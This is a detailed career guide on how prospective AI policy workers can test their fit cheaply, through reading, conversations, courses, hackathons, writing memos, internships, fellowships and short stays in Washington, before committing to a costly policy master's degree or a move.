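# Testing your fit for AI policy work before a graduate degree or a move to Washington

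## What fit means and why advisers say to test it first

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments regulate, fund, buy and use artificial intelligence. In the United States most federal jobs in the field are in Washington, DC, and many of the senior ones go to people with a graduate degree. So someone new to the field, such as a software engineer in Ohio or a final-year political science student, soon has to decide whether to pay for a master's degree in policy and whether to move to Washington, both of which are expensive. Career advisers usually advise trying the work in smaller ways first to learn about "fit," which roughly means how well someone would do the work and whether they would want to keep doing it. A fit test is any activity someone takes up partly to learn this, from reading a bill one evening to spending a year on a fellowship.

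Much of the advice comes from two organisations. 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people who want to do good with their careers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site of guides to jobs in technology policy. Neither is neutral, since 80,000 Hours recommends AI policy as a career and Horizon runs a fellowship for people entering it. When they tell someone to hold off on a degree, they mean that testing fit should come first.

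### The kinds of work

"Policy" covers jobs that have little in common from day to day. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a lawmaker's personal staff in Congress deal with constituents, scheduling, the press and a range of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and draft more of the laws. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and past ties to one party, including donations, rule a person out of many jobs with the other.

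Some AI policy jobs are in federal agencies such as the Commerce Department, which includes the institute that develops technical standards for AI and the bureau that administers export controls on chips. In these agencies, political appointees set direction and leave with the administration that chose them, while career civil servants carry out policy and stay on from one president to the next. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post because it takes so long to reach a senior one.

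Outside government, think tanks publish research and brief officials, and advocacy groups press for particular laws. Contractors such as RAND do analysis for agencies. State governments also hire, and their jobs are less competitive.

Someone who would happily spend three months on the details of chip exports may thrive at a think tank but be miserable in a lawmaker's personal office, where one week can include an AI hearing, a farm bill and a constituent's lost pension cheque. A bad month in one policy job is therefore weak evidence about fit for others. Fit also depends on temperament. 80,000 Hours describes Washington's culture as heavy on networking, status and influence, and suggests that people who find this draining consider research or technical governance instead.

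### Performance and enjoyment

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well a person can expect to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. Because fit depends on how well someone could perform after practice, a clumsy first memo does not settle whether they are suited to the work.

80,000 Hours treats fit in this sense as a multiplier, so a person's expected impact in a job is the job's average impact times their fit for it. By that formula, someone who would be twice as good as the typical think tank researcher but only average as a congressional aide should choose the think tank unless the aide's job matters more than twice as much. To show that the multiplier can be large, 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, in which the top tenth of performers made about half of the contributions and the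 bottom half made about 15%. It is unclear how far this applies to policy, where many people shape each law and their contributions can't be counted the way scientific papers can. 80,000 Hours also attributes some of the difference between performers to luck.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Testing your fit for policy careers* (last updated in January 2024) starts with the other sense of fit, which is whether the reader would enjoy policy work, or a particular role within it, or "be miserable". It then covers Congress, the executive branch and think tanks separately, so the question is really several questions about different roles.

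80,000 Hours also considers enjoyment, but it counts engaging work as a separate ingredient of a satisfying career, so the difference is partly one of classification. Still, performance and enjoyment don't always go together. A gifted drafter of legislation may hate the hours and leave after a year, and someone who loves the bustle of Capitol Hill may write muddled briefs. A writing exercise with honest feedback mostly tests performance, while a week of watching how staff spend their days is more useful for judging enjoyment.

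### What the commitments cost

A policy master's usually takes two years. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* puts tuition at the top schools at about $31,000 to $66,000 a year for 2023–24, and several have raised their prices since. Columbia charges $74,222 for 2026–27, according to its *Tuition and Fees*. Georgetown's master's in security studies, the degree 80,000 Hours singles out most often, requires 36 credits at $2,758 each, according to the university's *Admissions and Tuition*, for a total of $99,288, up from about $88,300 three years earlier.

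Living costs and lost wages add to the price of a degree. Harvard Kennedy School's *Tuition and Fees* lists tuition of $64,340 for 2026–27 and a total cost of attendance of $103,759, which includes nine months of living expenses. Someone who leaves a $70,000 job for two years also gives up $140,000 in pay before tax. Many schools in Washington reduce this loss by teaching in the evening and expecting students to hold policy jobs or internships during the degree.

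Borrowing has become harder too. Until July 2026, graduate students could take federal loans up to the full cost of attendance, according to George Washington University's *Graduate Financial Aid Is Changing in 2026*. The government has since closed that programme, Grad PLUS, to new borrowers. Most graduate students can now borrow $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, according to Georgetown University's *Key Changes to Federal Student Loans Effective in July 2026*. Law students can borrow more because law is on the government's list of professional fields, which does not include public policy. A new Harvard student without aid or savings would have to find about $83,000 a year from other sources. 80,000 Hours' page, written before the change, still suggests Grad PLUS as an early place to look for funding.

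Some students pay less than this. Princeton and Yale charge their policy master's students no tuition, and about 30% of Georgetown's incoming security studies class has received merit aid, mostly worth between 12.5% and 40% of tuition. In *Policy school can be a really good deal*, Anschell argues that far more people should apply to the two free programmes, noting that Harvard's gets seven times as many applications as Yale's. Anschell also says that the degree itself can test fit, because many schools place students with partner organisations. That is true, and it makes a funded place considerably more attractive, but it is a poor reason to borrow $100,000 to find out whether one likes policy.

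Georgetown University's *2026-27 graduate program cost of attendance* budgets $22,320 for a student's housing and food, which gives some idea of what a move to Washington costs. A lease is fairly easy to get out of, unlike a degree, but the move is harder on people who give up a job or uproot a partner to go.

### Why work first, and who need not

80,000 Hours advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before a policy master's, mainly because people who go straight from college often have little idea what they want to work on, and may pick the wrong degree or not need one. It also sees the degree as a "career reset", after which employers care less about unrelated earlier jobs. Exploring before the degree therefore does little harm to a person's career, while two years of exploring afterwards would count against them.

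Work experience also helps with admission and financial aid, and it helps students tell which classes are relevant to the work they want. Working before the degree is already common. Students in Harvard's two-year public policy master's have had three years of work experience on average, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Learn About Applying*.

80,000 Hours allows several exceptions. Someone who has spent years in another field may need the degree to get into policy at all. Someone already confident about policy has less to learn from exploring, and someone who gets an offer from their first-choice school straight away does not need to strengthen their application. Going early also makes more sense for people who cannot get relevant experience without the degree, as many agencies and think tanks prefer graduate students even as interns. Combined five-year bachelor's and master's programmes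 can also justify an early start, though 80,000 Hours warns that they may tie a student to a weaker school.

The exception for confident people deserves some suspicion, because confidence based on a summer in a Senate office is better evidence of fit than confidence based on reading about AI risk. 80,000 Hours does not say how to tell the two apart, but a few weeks of testing would help.

### Two ladders of tests

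Both organisations order fit tests from the smallest commitment to the largest, and 80,000 Hours tells people to reconsider after each step. Its method borrows from science. People rank their options, even if they are unsure of the ranking, then ask which facts would most change it and look for the easiest way to learn them. It suggests looking especially for anything that might rule out the top option.

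The table matches its six rungs with Horizon's three tiers by length of time.

| Time | 80,000 Hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 hours | Read career reviews and research; ask a language model what the jobs are like | Cheap (hours to days) |
| 2 hours | Speak to someone in the field | Cheap |
| 2 hours | Ask a friend for an outside view | Cheap |
| 20 hours | Speak to three more people in the field; read one or two books | Cheap |
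| 1–4 weeks | Apply for jobs, volunteer or do a side project | Medium effort (weeks to months) |
| 2–24 months | Work placement, internship or graduate study | Medium effort for an internship; high effort (months to years) for longer commitments |

The first four rungs take at most 29 hours in total, less than a working week. If doing them had a one in a hundred chance of stopping someone from paying Georgetown's tuition for a degree that was worthless to them, the average saving would be about $990, or $34 for each hour spent. The saving would be smaller if the degree were still worth something to a person who then left policy, and 80,000 Hours thinks it would be.

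Horizon's *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* describes interning in Washington as typically the best way to test one's fit. However, Horizon rates an internship as medium effort, and 80,000 Hours places it among the most demanding steps, alongside graduate study. An internship takes a summer, and it may be out of reach for people with rent to pay or a job to keep. Less demanding tests are useful partly because they help a person decide whether an internship is worth the time.

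80,000 Hours recommends investigating until your best guess stops changing or the time you set aside runs out. Decisions that are harder to undo deserve more time. In its example, medical school can justify months of investigation, while a job you can easily leave justifies much less. A policy master's is closer to medical school in this respect, and a three-month sublet in Washington is closer to the job.

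### Two mistakes

Horizon wants its readers to avoid two errors: going into work they will dislike, and ruling themselves out too early.

According to 80,000 Hours, people fall into the first because they think of a career in terms of its image. They imagine the professor lecturing in tweed and forget the hours alone with grant applications. People do the same with policy careers when they imagine a briefing at the White House and forget the days spent scheduling, redrafting and waiting for other people's comments.

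80,000 Hours reports that people also make the opposite mistake, dismissing whole areas, including government, when they don't know what the work involves day to day. Others give up after one rejection or discouraging remark. Because even employers predict performance poorly, 80,000 Hours recommends averaging the opinions of at least five people who know the field instead of relying on one.

One of these mistakes is easier to discover than the other. Someone who takes a job they hate will know within months, though they will have lost some time, while someone who never applies gets no evidence that they were wrong. That is a reason to set a lower bar for trying the next small test than for enrolling in anything, and to avoid concluding much from one dull course.

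### The objection from urgency

If AI is advancing quickly, years of testing and study may take up the period when policy matters most. 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It says that openings for new policy can appear and vanish fast, and that people already in government are the ones in a position to use them. It also says that urgency counts against any graduate degree, especially a US doctorate on an unrelated topic, which takes about six years. But it thinks urgency is rarely a decisive reason against a master's for someone who otherwise wants to work in AI policy, because the degree is fairly short, students can often work during it, and many senior posts are hard to reach without one.

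That reply dates from the same period as its 2023–24 tuition tables, and it depends on a career being long enough for senior posts to matter. Someone who expects the important decisions within three or four years has reason to give it less weight and to look first at congressional and advocacy jobs, where employers less often ask for a graduate degree.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours gave a much shorter estimate in 2026, saying that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. This estimate covers the whole field, including technical and operational jobs, and is based on the adviser's impressions from hundreds of calls, with no count of those who tried and failed. The same adviser says people without relevant experience may first need about a year in an intermediate job, such as congressional staffing.

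Urgency is a weak reason to skip the early tests of fit. Twenty-nine hours is too little time to delay anyone meaningfully. 80,000 Hours recommends working for one to three years before a master's, and a person can spend those years in policy if someone will hire them.

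## Tests that take hours to weeks: reading, conversations, courses, hackathons and writing

The easiest way to try policy work is to read a law. Most policy areas have a few central texts that everyone in the field works from, and in AI policy one of these is the EU AI Act. It runs to more than 100 pages, but 20 or 30 of them contain most of the substance. A beginner can read those in a weekend, form a view of the law's strengths and weaknesses, and write down what they would change. Another weekend exercise is to watch a parliamentary committee debate AI, work out where the members disagree, and draft the next speech. In US congressional hearings, members spend most of their time questioning witnesses, so a closer equivalent is to draft a member's next five minutes of questions, as staff do.

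Noticing which parts were absorbing is more useful than judging the result. Its quality hardly matters at this stage, since two days is too short to form a well-informed view of a major law. Wanting to pursue further questions afterwards is a mild sign that someone would enjoy the work. Someone who liked the debate but found the law tedious might consider advocacy or a job in a legislator's office before research.

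The main danger is that beginners find the text baffling and decide they aren't clever enough for policy. Legal drafting is hard for everyone at first, and committee debates are hard to follow without a lot of background. People with technical training may do better to read a plain summary before the law's articles. Confusion after one weekend is almost no evidence about fit, and boredom is slightly better evidence, though the reader may only be bored with that law.

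### Conversations with practitioners

Neither exercise shows what people in these jobs do all day. 80,000 Hours thinks anyone who can't describe a typical day in a job should make finding out a priority, because how engaging the work is from hour to hour predicts job satisfaction better than status does. Asking someone what they did yesterday, or how they split last week between meetings, writing and waiting for approval, may get a more specific answer than asking what the job is like.

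The work also changes with seniority. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage writes that a manager's time goes disproportionately to meetings, with some left for reading, internal memos and comments on other people's papers. Before managing a team, Brundage spent more time deep in one topic, leading projects that typically took months. A newcomer who would love the junior job may therefore not want the management job it leads to.

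80,000 Hours suggests gauging how well you are likely to perform by asking people which traits lead to success in the field and how you compare on them. The best people to ask are those who have hired for such jobs.

Finding people to talk to is easier than most beginners expect. A recent congressional intern, writing in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter *Launchpad*, recommends approaching people who hold the jobs you might want in two or three years. It is reasonable to cold-email alumni of your university, people from your home state and people who work on your topic. The intern also suggests ending each conversation by asking who else to talk to.

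But a chain of introductions can stay within one office or one party, and nearly everyone in it will still be working in policy. Someone who quit after a year is probably a better guide to what makes the work miserable, so it is worth having one of the four conversations on 80,000 Hours' ladder with someone who left.

### Courses

A course takes longer and tests whether someone stays interested through sustained reading. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, for example, is a free online course that takes about 40 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. Applicants don't need a technical background or an earlier course, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes admission as selective.

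Participants find out whether they can defend a policy view in front of others and revise it when they are wrong. The course doesn't test whether they can write to order for a boss with different priorities, and it includes no research placement. BlueDot lists RAND and the AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many alumni tried for such jobs. Admission is selective, so some of those hired would presumably have got these jobs without the course.

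Courses can also become a way of putting off the work. The organiser of a policy-writing competition, who also leads BlueDot discussion groups, writes in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* that participants struggle most with what to do next. The organiser is reluctant to recommend another course and often tells them to start publishing their own writing.

People who would rather meet practitioners in person can apply for a three-day workshop in Washington that Horizon runs with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists the dates as August 21–23, with applications closing two months earlier. The organisers intend it for people deciding whether and how to pursue AI policy.

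### Policy hackathons

A policy hackathon is a short contest in which people write policy proposals, usually in small teams. For Berkeley AI Safety Initiative's *US AI Policy Hackathon*, pairs of students had from January 23 to February 1, 2026 to write about deepfakes in elections, data centres or export controls. They submitted a two-page executive summary that recommended a policy, gave evidence for it and explained how the government would carry it out. Under the entry rules, *Policy Brief Submission and Formatting*, judges graded entries on completeness, source quality, originality and feasibility. The organisers invited finalists to expand their summaries into full briefs and present them in Berkeley on March 1, with travel paid, for a share of more than $4,000. The event page lists 327 attendees.

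Some hackathons test a different kind of work, technical governance. In Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, which ran from 9am to 9pm on both days of a weekend in early 2026, teams built software tools that could help verify international agreements on AI. The organisers offered $2,000 in prizes and direct interviews for a job and two fellowships. An engineer who enjoyed the weekend would have some evidence that technical governance suits them, but very little evidence about whether they would like working for a senator.

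The competition described in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* came closer to an official's job. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, gave entrants five forecasts about AI and a four-page template like those officials use to advise political leaders. Entrants had about five weeks to choose a forecast, set out options for a particular leader and recommend one. Judges with backgrounds in areas such as national security and AI policy graded the 29 entries. The organiser published all of them and planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers.

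Even so, these contests leave out most of what makes government slow. The Swift Centre's organiser says officials first monitor an issue, then raise it with senior leaders and wait for direction before writing up options. After the decision, they still have to draft the law or run a consultation. A hackathon team goes straight to the options, with no other department to object and no minister to change course halfway through. The judges may also reward an original idea that an agency's lawyers would quickly reject.

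Doing well at a hackathon is modest evidence that someone can write quickly and work with a partner. The partner may be the reason for a bad result, and someone who hated the rush may still be happy with work that takes eight months.

### The policy writing sample

A policy writing sample is a short memo, brief or comment written for a decision-maker that the writer can later show to employers. It deserves more time than the other quick tests because many employers ask for one anyway. *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), written by a fellow for the site of TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, calls waiting for the perfect moment to start writing a trap. People still learn the field's concepts and debates by writing rough early memos.

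What to write depends on the job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service advises people who want think tank jobs to write a policy brief or blog post. For jobs in Congress, it rates a strong letter to a constituent above a ten-page research paper. A memo is the safest choice for someone undecided, because nearly every employer wants to see that a candidate can explain a complicated issue and lay out the options.

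Suppose a software engineer in Ohio decides to write two pages about data centres. Whether the state should make large data centres publish their electricity and water use is a narrow enough question for that length, while "How should Ohio regulate data centres?" is too broad. The chair of the state Senate's energy committee is an obvious reader. The engineer looks up who that is and reads the senator's past votes and statements, because an argument that would persuade an environmental group may not persuade a senator worried about losing investment to Indiana.

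The engineer puts the recommendation first. Ann Hardman, a State Department officer quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *Practitioner Insight*, says new drafters find this surprisingly hard because academic papers build up to their conclusion like a mystery novel. Nick Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told Harvard Kennedy School that the best memos assume a reader with no background, avoid jargon and are "painfully short".

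After a paragraph on the problem, the engineer sets out three options: leaving the matter to local governments, requiring confidential reports to a state regulator, or requiring public reports. For each option, the engineer gives a cost, a likely opponent and a prediction. The Swift Centre's organiser argues that policy is essentially predicting the future and how an intervention would change it, and that writers rarely state either prediction explicitly. So the engineer estimates how many operators would publish their figures without a law, and how many more would with one. The memo ends with the first thing the senator would have to do.

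The engineer then sends the draft memo to two or three practitioners, such as a former committee aide and someone at a state agency. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* recommends getting feedback from people outside academia where possible. Specific questions get better answers than "any thoughts?", so the engineer could ask each reader where they would have stopped reading and whether they would have passed the memo to their boss.

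The aide might reply that the memo leaves out which agency would collect the figures and who would pay for the extra staff. The official might add that companies will call their electricity use a trade secret. The engineer would then have to name an agency, find the money, and perhaps switch to confidential reports.

This revision is probably the most informative part of the test. 80,000 Hours thinks how fast people improve, compared with others of similar experience, is likely to predict their long-term success better than their current level does. The engineer also learns whether they found criticism of their work interesting or just unpleasant, which matters in a job where other people rewrite most drafts. The exercise still leaves out much of the job, since the senator never asked for the memo and no colleague had to agree to it.

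### The one-month rule

If you want to go on to write several pieces, 80,000 Hours suggests posting your analyses on a blog and asking people whose judgement you respect for feedback. It considers it an excellent sign if you enjoy the work and get good results. If you go about a month without positive feedback or much sense of progress, it advises against putting much more time into solo research.

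However, many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work, especially early on, and might do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme. But 80,000 Hours also says that most research is fairly independent, so a person who can only be productive in a close team will probably not suit most research careers. An unproductive month of working alone could mean either that someone needs more support at this stage or that research doesn't suit them. Joining a discussion course or writing the next brief with a partner is an easy way to help tell which, and is worth doing before enrolling in a degree to get a mentor.

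The rule also depends on what counts as a month and as feedback. Four weeks of evenings might add up to only 25 hours. A blog that nobody reads gets no praise either, so the month should start once a few competent people have read the work. The rule is about research, so someone who stalls when working alone might still do well in a congressional office, where they would be around other people all day.

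### When AI can draft the memo

A language model can now produce a polished two-page memo in seconds, which affects how useful a writing sample is, but differently for the writer and the employer.

How much writers learn from a memo depends on how much of the thinking they did themselves. Someone who tidies up a model's draft has tested their editing but learned little about whether they can structure an argument or enjoy doing so. Writing the first draft unaided and then asking a model to criticise it keeps most of the test's value, and the model can catch a missing cost estimate before a busy practitioner has to. People who get policy jobs will probably use AI in them, so a second memo written with a model's help is also a fair test.

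Employers have a harder problem, and the best recent evidence comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether workers completed the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market where employers could learn nothing from written proposals, they hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

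Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found that AI tools made cover letters on Freelancer less informative, but they found no effect on overall hiring rates or wages. They warn that this loss of information could matter more in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

The effect can even reverse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, found in experiments on hiring and start-up investing that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4–9% less accurate on average. But evaluators became more accurate about applicants from countries where English is not the main language, because ChatGPT helped the real experts among them more than the others. Evaluators also wanted 6–9% more of the costlier evidence, such as background checks.

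A short pitch for a coding job is very different from a policy memo with sources, so these figures don't carry over directly, though the direction probably does. A polished memo from a stranger is now weak evidence that the stranger writes well, and an employer who cares about writing will look for evidence that is harder to fake. Ireland's public service recruiter, publicjobs, already allows candidates to use AI on application forms but bans it in tests and interviews.

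A writing sample can still show what question you chose and whether you understood the reader, provided you can defend it in an interview. It helps to keep your drafts and the comments on them, and to be ready to explain why you rejected the other options. A practitioner who watched the memo improve can also vouch for you. Their endorsement may count for more than before, since *Labor market signals* (2026), a study based on field experiments, found that recruiters who learned about AI use placed more value on good letters written by people.

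### Applying for jobs as a test

80,000 Hours also recommends applying for lots of jobs as an experiment, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail and are usually best placed to judge fit. Applying is free but takes hours of filling in forms and writing cover letters. An offer is useful even to someone who is unsure about taking it.

A rejection is much harder to interpret. Many policy employers fill jobs through their networks and never advertise them, and a past internship with the wrong party can rule out a strong candidate. When 200 people apply for one post, the employer turns down most of those who could do it well.

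A run of rejections is weak evidence of poor fit. If a well-suited applicant has a 5% chance of an offer from each application and a poorly suited one has a 1% chance, ten applications would all fail about 60% of the time for the first and about 90% of the time for the second. Someone who started at even odds of being well suited would still have a 40% chance after ten rejections, while at least one offer would have raised it to about 81%. These percentages are made up, but wherever offers are rare, an offer will be stronger evidence than a run of rejections.

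You can learn more from the stage at which an application fails than from the final decision. If you keep reaching interviews, several employers have thought you might be able to do the job. Applicants who never get past the first form may have a badly written résumé, which someone who hires in policy can often spot in ten minutes. It makes sense to fix that before concluding anything about fit.

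### Reading the results

Test results are easier to judge against a guess made beforehand. Someone who first ranks their options, such as "think tank first, Congress second, stay in software third", can check after each test whether the order has changed and why. It helps to record performance separately from enjoyment, and to note whether the second attempt was better than the first and whether any praise came from someone who knows the job.

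80,000 Hours advises people to stop researching once their best guess has settled or their time is up, and then to try that best guess for a while. They may still be very unsure at that point, even though further research has stopped being useful.

The rule can mislead people who repeat the same kind of test. Someone who writes three memos alone and enjoys them all will have a stable first choice, but will have learned little about a job that consists mainly of meetings. If none of their tests could have ruled out their first choice, they should try one that might before stopping, such as a blunt conversation with someone who left that job.

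## Tests that take months: internships, short fellowships and a trial stay in Washington

An intern spends a few months in a policy office, and so sees the meetings and delays that a weekend exercise leaves out. Their daily work depends on the office.

Interns for a member of Congress typically answer phones, sort constituents' letters, give tours of the Capitol and take notes at hearings. Some also draft replies to constituents or research a bill for a staffer. In *Apply to fall policy internships (we can help)*, ES and Agarwalla (2023) say that applying takes fairly little effort for the reward. One of them got a semester in a congressional office with an off-the-cuff application, but that is a single success story from someone who went on to work for the government.

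Federal agencies often give students work on internal procedures. In May 2026 the Department of Labor wanted a student to document how it reviews and approves uses of AI, according to federalgovernmentjobs.us' *AI Governance & Responsible Innovation Support Job in Washington, DC* (2026). A State Department office advertised on USAJOBS (2026), the federal jobs site, for a student to interview its officials and merge their recurring reports into one weekly exercise. Neither student would decide policy, but most civil servants don't do that on most days either, so a student who finds such work dull has learned that an agency job may not suit them.

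Think tank interns usually split their time between research and events. One Washington listing, *Intern, Tech Policy (Summer 2026)*, combined research on AI and digital regulation with helping to run panels and workshops. Brookings lets its technology policy interns attend meetings and public events, according to a copy of its advertisement on the jobs site Teal.

In all three places, interns have less responsibility than staff and know less of the background. An intern may summarise a hearing, but a legislative assistant has to decide what the senator should say about it and takes the blame if it goes badly. The intern may never hear why the office dropped an idea, because the decision was made in a meeting interns don't attend. So a person can be bored by an internship and still suit the job two levels up, or enjoy the receptions as an intern and later hate the pressure of a staff job.

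The Horizon Institute's guide to testing fit recommends watching full-time colleagues and asking them about their work. An intern could ask a legislative assistant for twenty minutes every Friday to discuss what took up the assistant's week and which parts they would gladly hand to someone else. An intern who doesn't want to do the assistant's work has much better evidence of poor fit than one who doesn't want to answer the phones.

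### Remote or in person

Both agency projects above belong to Semester of Service, a new programme of unpaid student placements. The placements take 8 to 20 hours a week for at least 90 days, and many are remote or hybrid, according to the *Guide for Academic Institutions on Semester of Service Student Volunteer Program* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. A student in Ohio could do a remote placement without paying Washington rent or giving up a part-time job.

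But a remote intern sees little beyond their own task and the calls on their calendar. The internship is a fair test of whether they can produce analysis for a supervisor, but it doesn't tell them much about whether they would like an office where people settle things in informal conversations. Interns can recover some of what they miss by asking to listen in on team meetings and arranging short calls with colleagues. In-person internships are usually the better test for people who can afford them, provided the rest of the team also comes in, which is worth asking about before accepting.

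### Short fellowships

People who have left university or already have a profession can apply for short fellowships. Two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and GovAI, run three-month programmes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, run the 12-week Mirzayan fellowship. The Horizon Fellowship lasts longer and is more like an ordinary job.

The terms below come from IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the National Academies' *The Christine Mirzayan Science and Technology Policy Graduate Fellowship Program*, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applications for all these rounds have closed, but the next rounds will probably have similar terms.

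| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS (Washington, London or remote) | 3 months, from February 22, 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | No policy experience needed; Washington track needs the right to work in the US |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months, from January 18, 2027 | $21,000 plus travel support | Anyone with the right to work in the US, including undergraduates |
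| GovAI, London (applied track) | 3 months, from January 18, 2027 | £12,000 plus travel support | No fixed requirements; GovAI can sponsor visas |
| Mirzayan, Washington | 12 weeks, from August 24, 2026 | $11,000 plus travel | People finishing a doctorate or other terminal degree, or within five years of one; no visa sponsorship |
| Horizon, Washington | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others; renewable | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ a year, by seniority | Anyone with the right to work in the US; no policy experience needed |

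GovAI's Washington fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then research a topic of their choice, meeting a supervisor weekly. IAPS's research track is similar. Both are good tests of think tank research, because fellows have to turn an open question into something publishable, but weak tests of work in Congress or an agency, where staff rarely choose their topics and may have only an afternoon for each. The applied tracks suit people who don't want to be researchers. Past IAPS fellows have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications, and some of GovAI's London projects in summer 2026 came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

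Three months can also be too short. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, though some may have done so because they had no job lined up.

Mirzayan fellows join a unit of the National Academies and write a policy memo as a group, which tests how well they tolerate writing by committee. They attend in person, although many of the staff work partly from home. Applicants must have nearly finished a terminal degree or recently earned one, so the fellowship is little use to someone deciding on a first graduate degree. The Academies paused selection for the 2026 round before resuming it, so applicants may need another plan.

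Horizon places its fellows in full-time jobs at think tanks, federal agencies and congressional offices, where the host directs all of their work. A fellow has a boss with other priorities and stays long enough to see a project stall or change direction. That makes it the best of these tests for judging whether someone would want the job for years. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience, can only go to think tanks, so a new graduate who wants to try Congress will have to do it through an internship or an ordinary junior job. Because Horizon pays the salary, a host's offer is weaker evidence of ability than an offer from an employer spending its own money.

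People who applied to Horizon by August 30, 2026 would start work in summer 2027, after part-time remote training from January to March and two months of matching with hosts. Rutgers says the training lasts ten weeks. Fellows can keep their existing jobs during training and matching, so they have several more months to learn about the work before resigning.

These programmes are all small. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows, and Horizon had 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to a job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. IAPS, GovAI and Horizon don't give applicant numbers in their announcements, so their acceptance rates can only be estimated from similar programmes. An 11-month policy fellowship at the University of Chicago took 15 of nearly 800 applicants, just under 2%, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Fifteen Elite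 Students Selected Inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026). ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, hired 31 of 631 applicants in 2023, about 5%.

Someone with a 5% chance at each of four programmes would have about a 19% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent, which they won't quite be. It makes sense to apply to several and keep other tests going meanwhile. Applying can also be a useful test, because GovAI and Horizon both pay shortlisted candidates to do a work test, which gives them a small sample of the work even if they go no further.

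### Trying Washington before moving

The shortest worthwhile trial is a week of meetings. A visitor could arrange ten or twelve conversations in advance with congressional staff, agency officials and think tank researchers, and fill the gaps with a public hearing and an evening event. It helps to commute at rush hour and to stay somewhere they could afford to live. August is a bad month to visit because Congress is usually in recess. By the end of the week, most people will know whether they find the city's networking tolerable.

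Even a week's visit gives too favourable an impression of Washington, because people are generous to visitors and don't give them work. Students can stay longer through a "Semester in DC" programme, spending a term in the city mainly on internships. *Consider "Semester in DC" programs if you're a US student* calls many of these programmes hidden gems because they help students find internships and contacts and are often much less competitive than other ways in. They make the most financial sense when the term counts towards a degree the student is already paying for.

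Everyone else needs a sublet or a paid placement for a trial stay in Washington. GovAI's Washington fellowship offers a paid three-month trial of the city. Even IAPS's remote fellows spend their first two weeks there, with help paying for travel and accommodation.

There is a reasonable case for moving to Washington without doing these tests first. Most federal policy jobs and contacts are there, and someone who lives in the city can meet a hiring manager and start work within days, which matters in congressional offices that need to replace a staffer quickly. They also meet people by chance, and those acquaintances become more useful over time. IAPS reports that fellows on its Washington track count relationships with the others in the office among the most valuable parts of the programme. By this argument, waiting for certainty about fit delays these benefits, and living in the city is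 one of the fastest ways to learn about fit.

The argument works well for a single person who has six months of savings or a remote job they can keep after moving. They can make contacts at little risk and leave when the lease ends. The argument works badly for someone who would have to resign and uproot a partner. Contacts are worth much less to a person who later leaves policy, and someone running out of money may take the first job available. For people in this position, an offer or a funded placement should come before the move. A three-month sublet is a good compromise for people in between.

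### Costs that are easy to miss

Georgetown budgets about $2,500 a month for a student's housing and food, if its figure covers a nine-month academic year. At that rate, a ten-week unpaid internship costs about $5,700, not counting lost wages. The Mirzayan stipend would leave about $4,100 before tax after housing and food, and fellows must find their own short-term housing.

For people with jobs, the bigger risk is usually having to resign. The basic IAPS stipend of $18,000 is slightly more than three months' pay on a $70,000 salary, but a fellow who resigns may have no job to return to. Three months of unpaid leave would remove most of that risk, so it is worth asking an employer for it before turning down a fellowship.

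For unpaid placements, the Department of Labor would only take students who could get academic credit or a stipend of at least $15 an hour from someone else, according to federalgovernmentjobs.us. OPM recommends Semester of Service to students who can't afford unpaid experiences. The program is itself unpaid, but its part-time hours leave room for a paid job. Brookings pays interns $18.40 an hour, according to Teal. The Future Leaders internship, which places students in federal and state agencies, paid $3,500 for 10 to 12 weeks at 20 hours a week in fall 2026, according to Go Government. That is roughly $15 to $17.50 an hour.

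Horizon's Career Accelerator, a remote programme that runs from September to May, can pay for a few months of an internship or help a mid-career professional through a transition of 3 to 12 months, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

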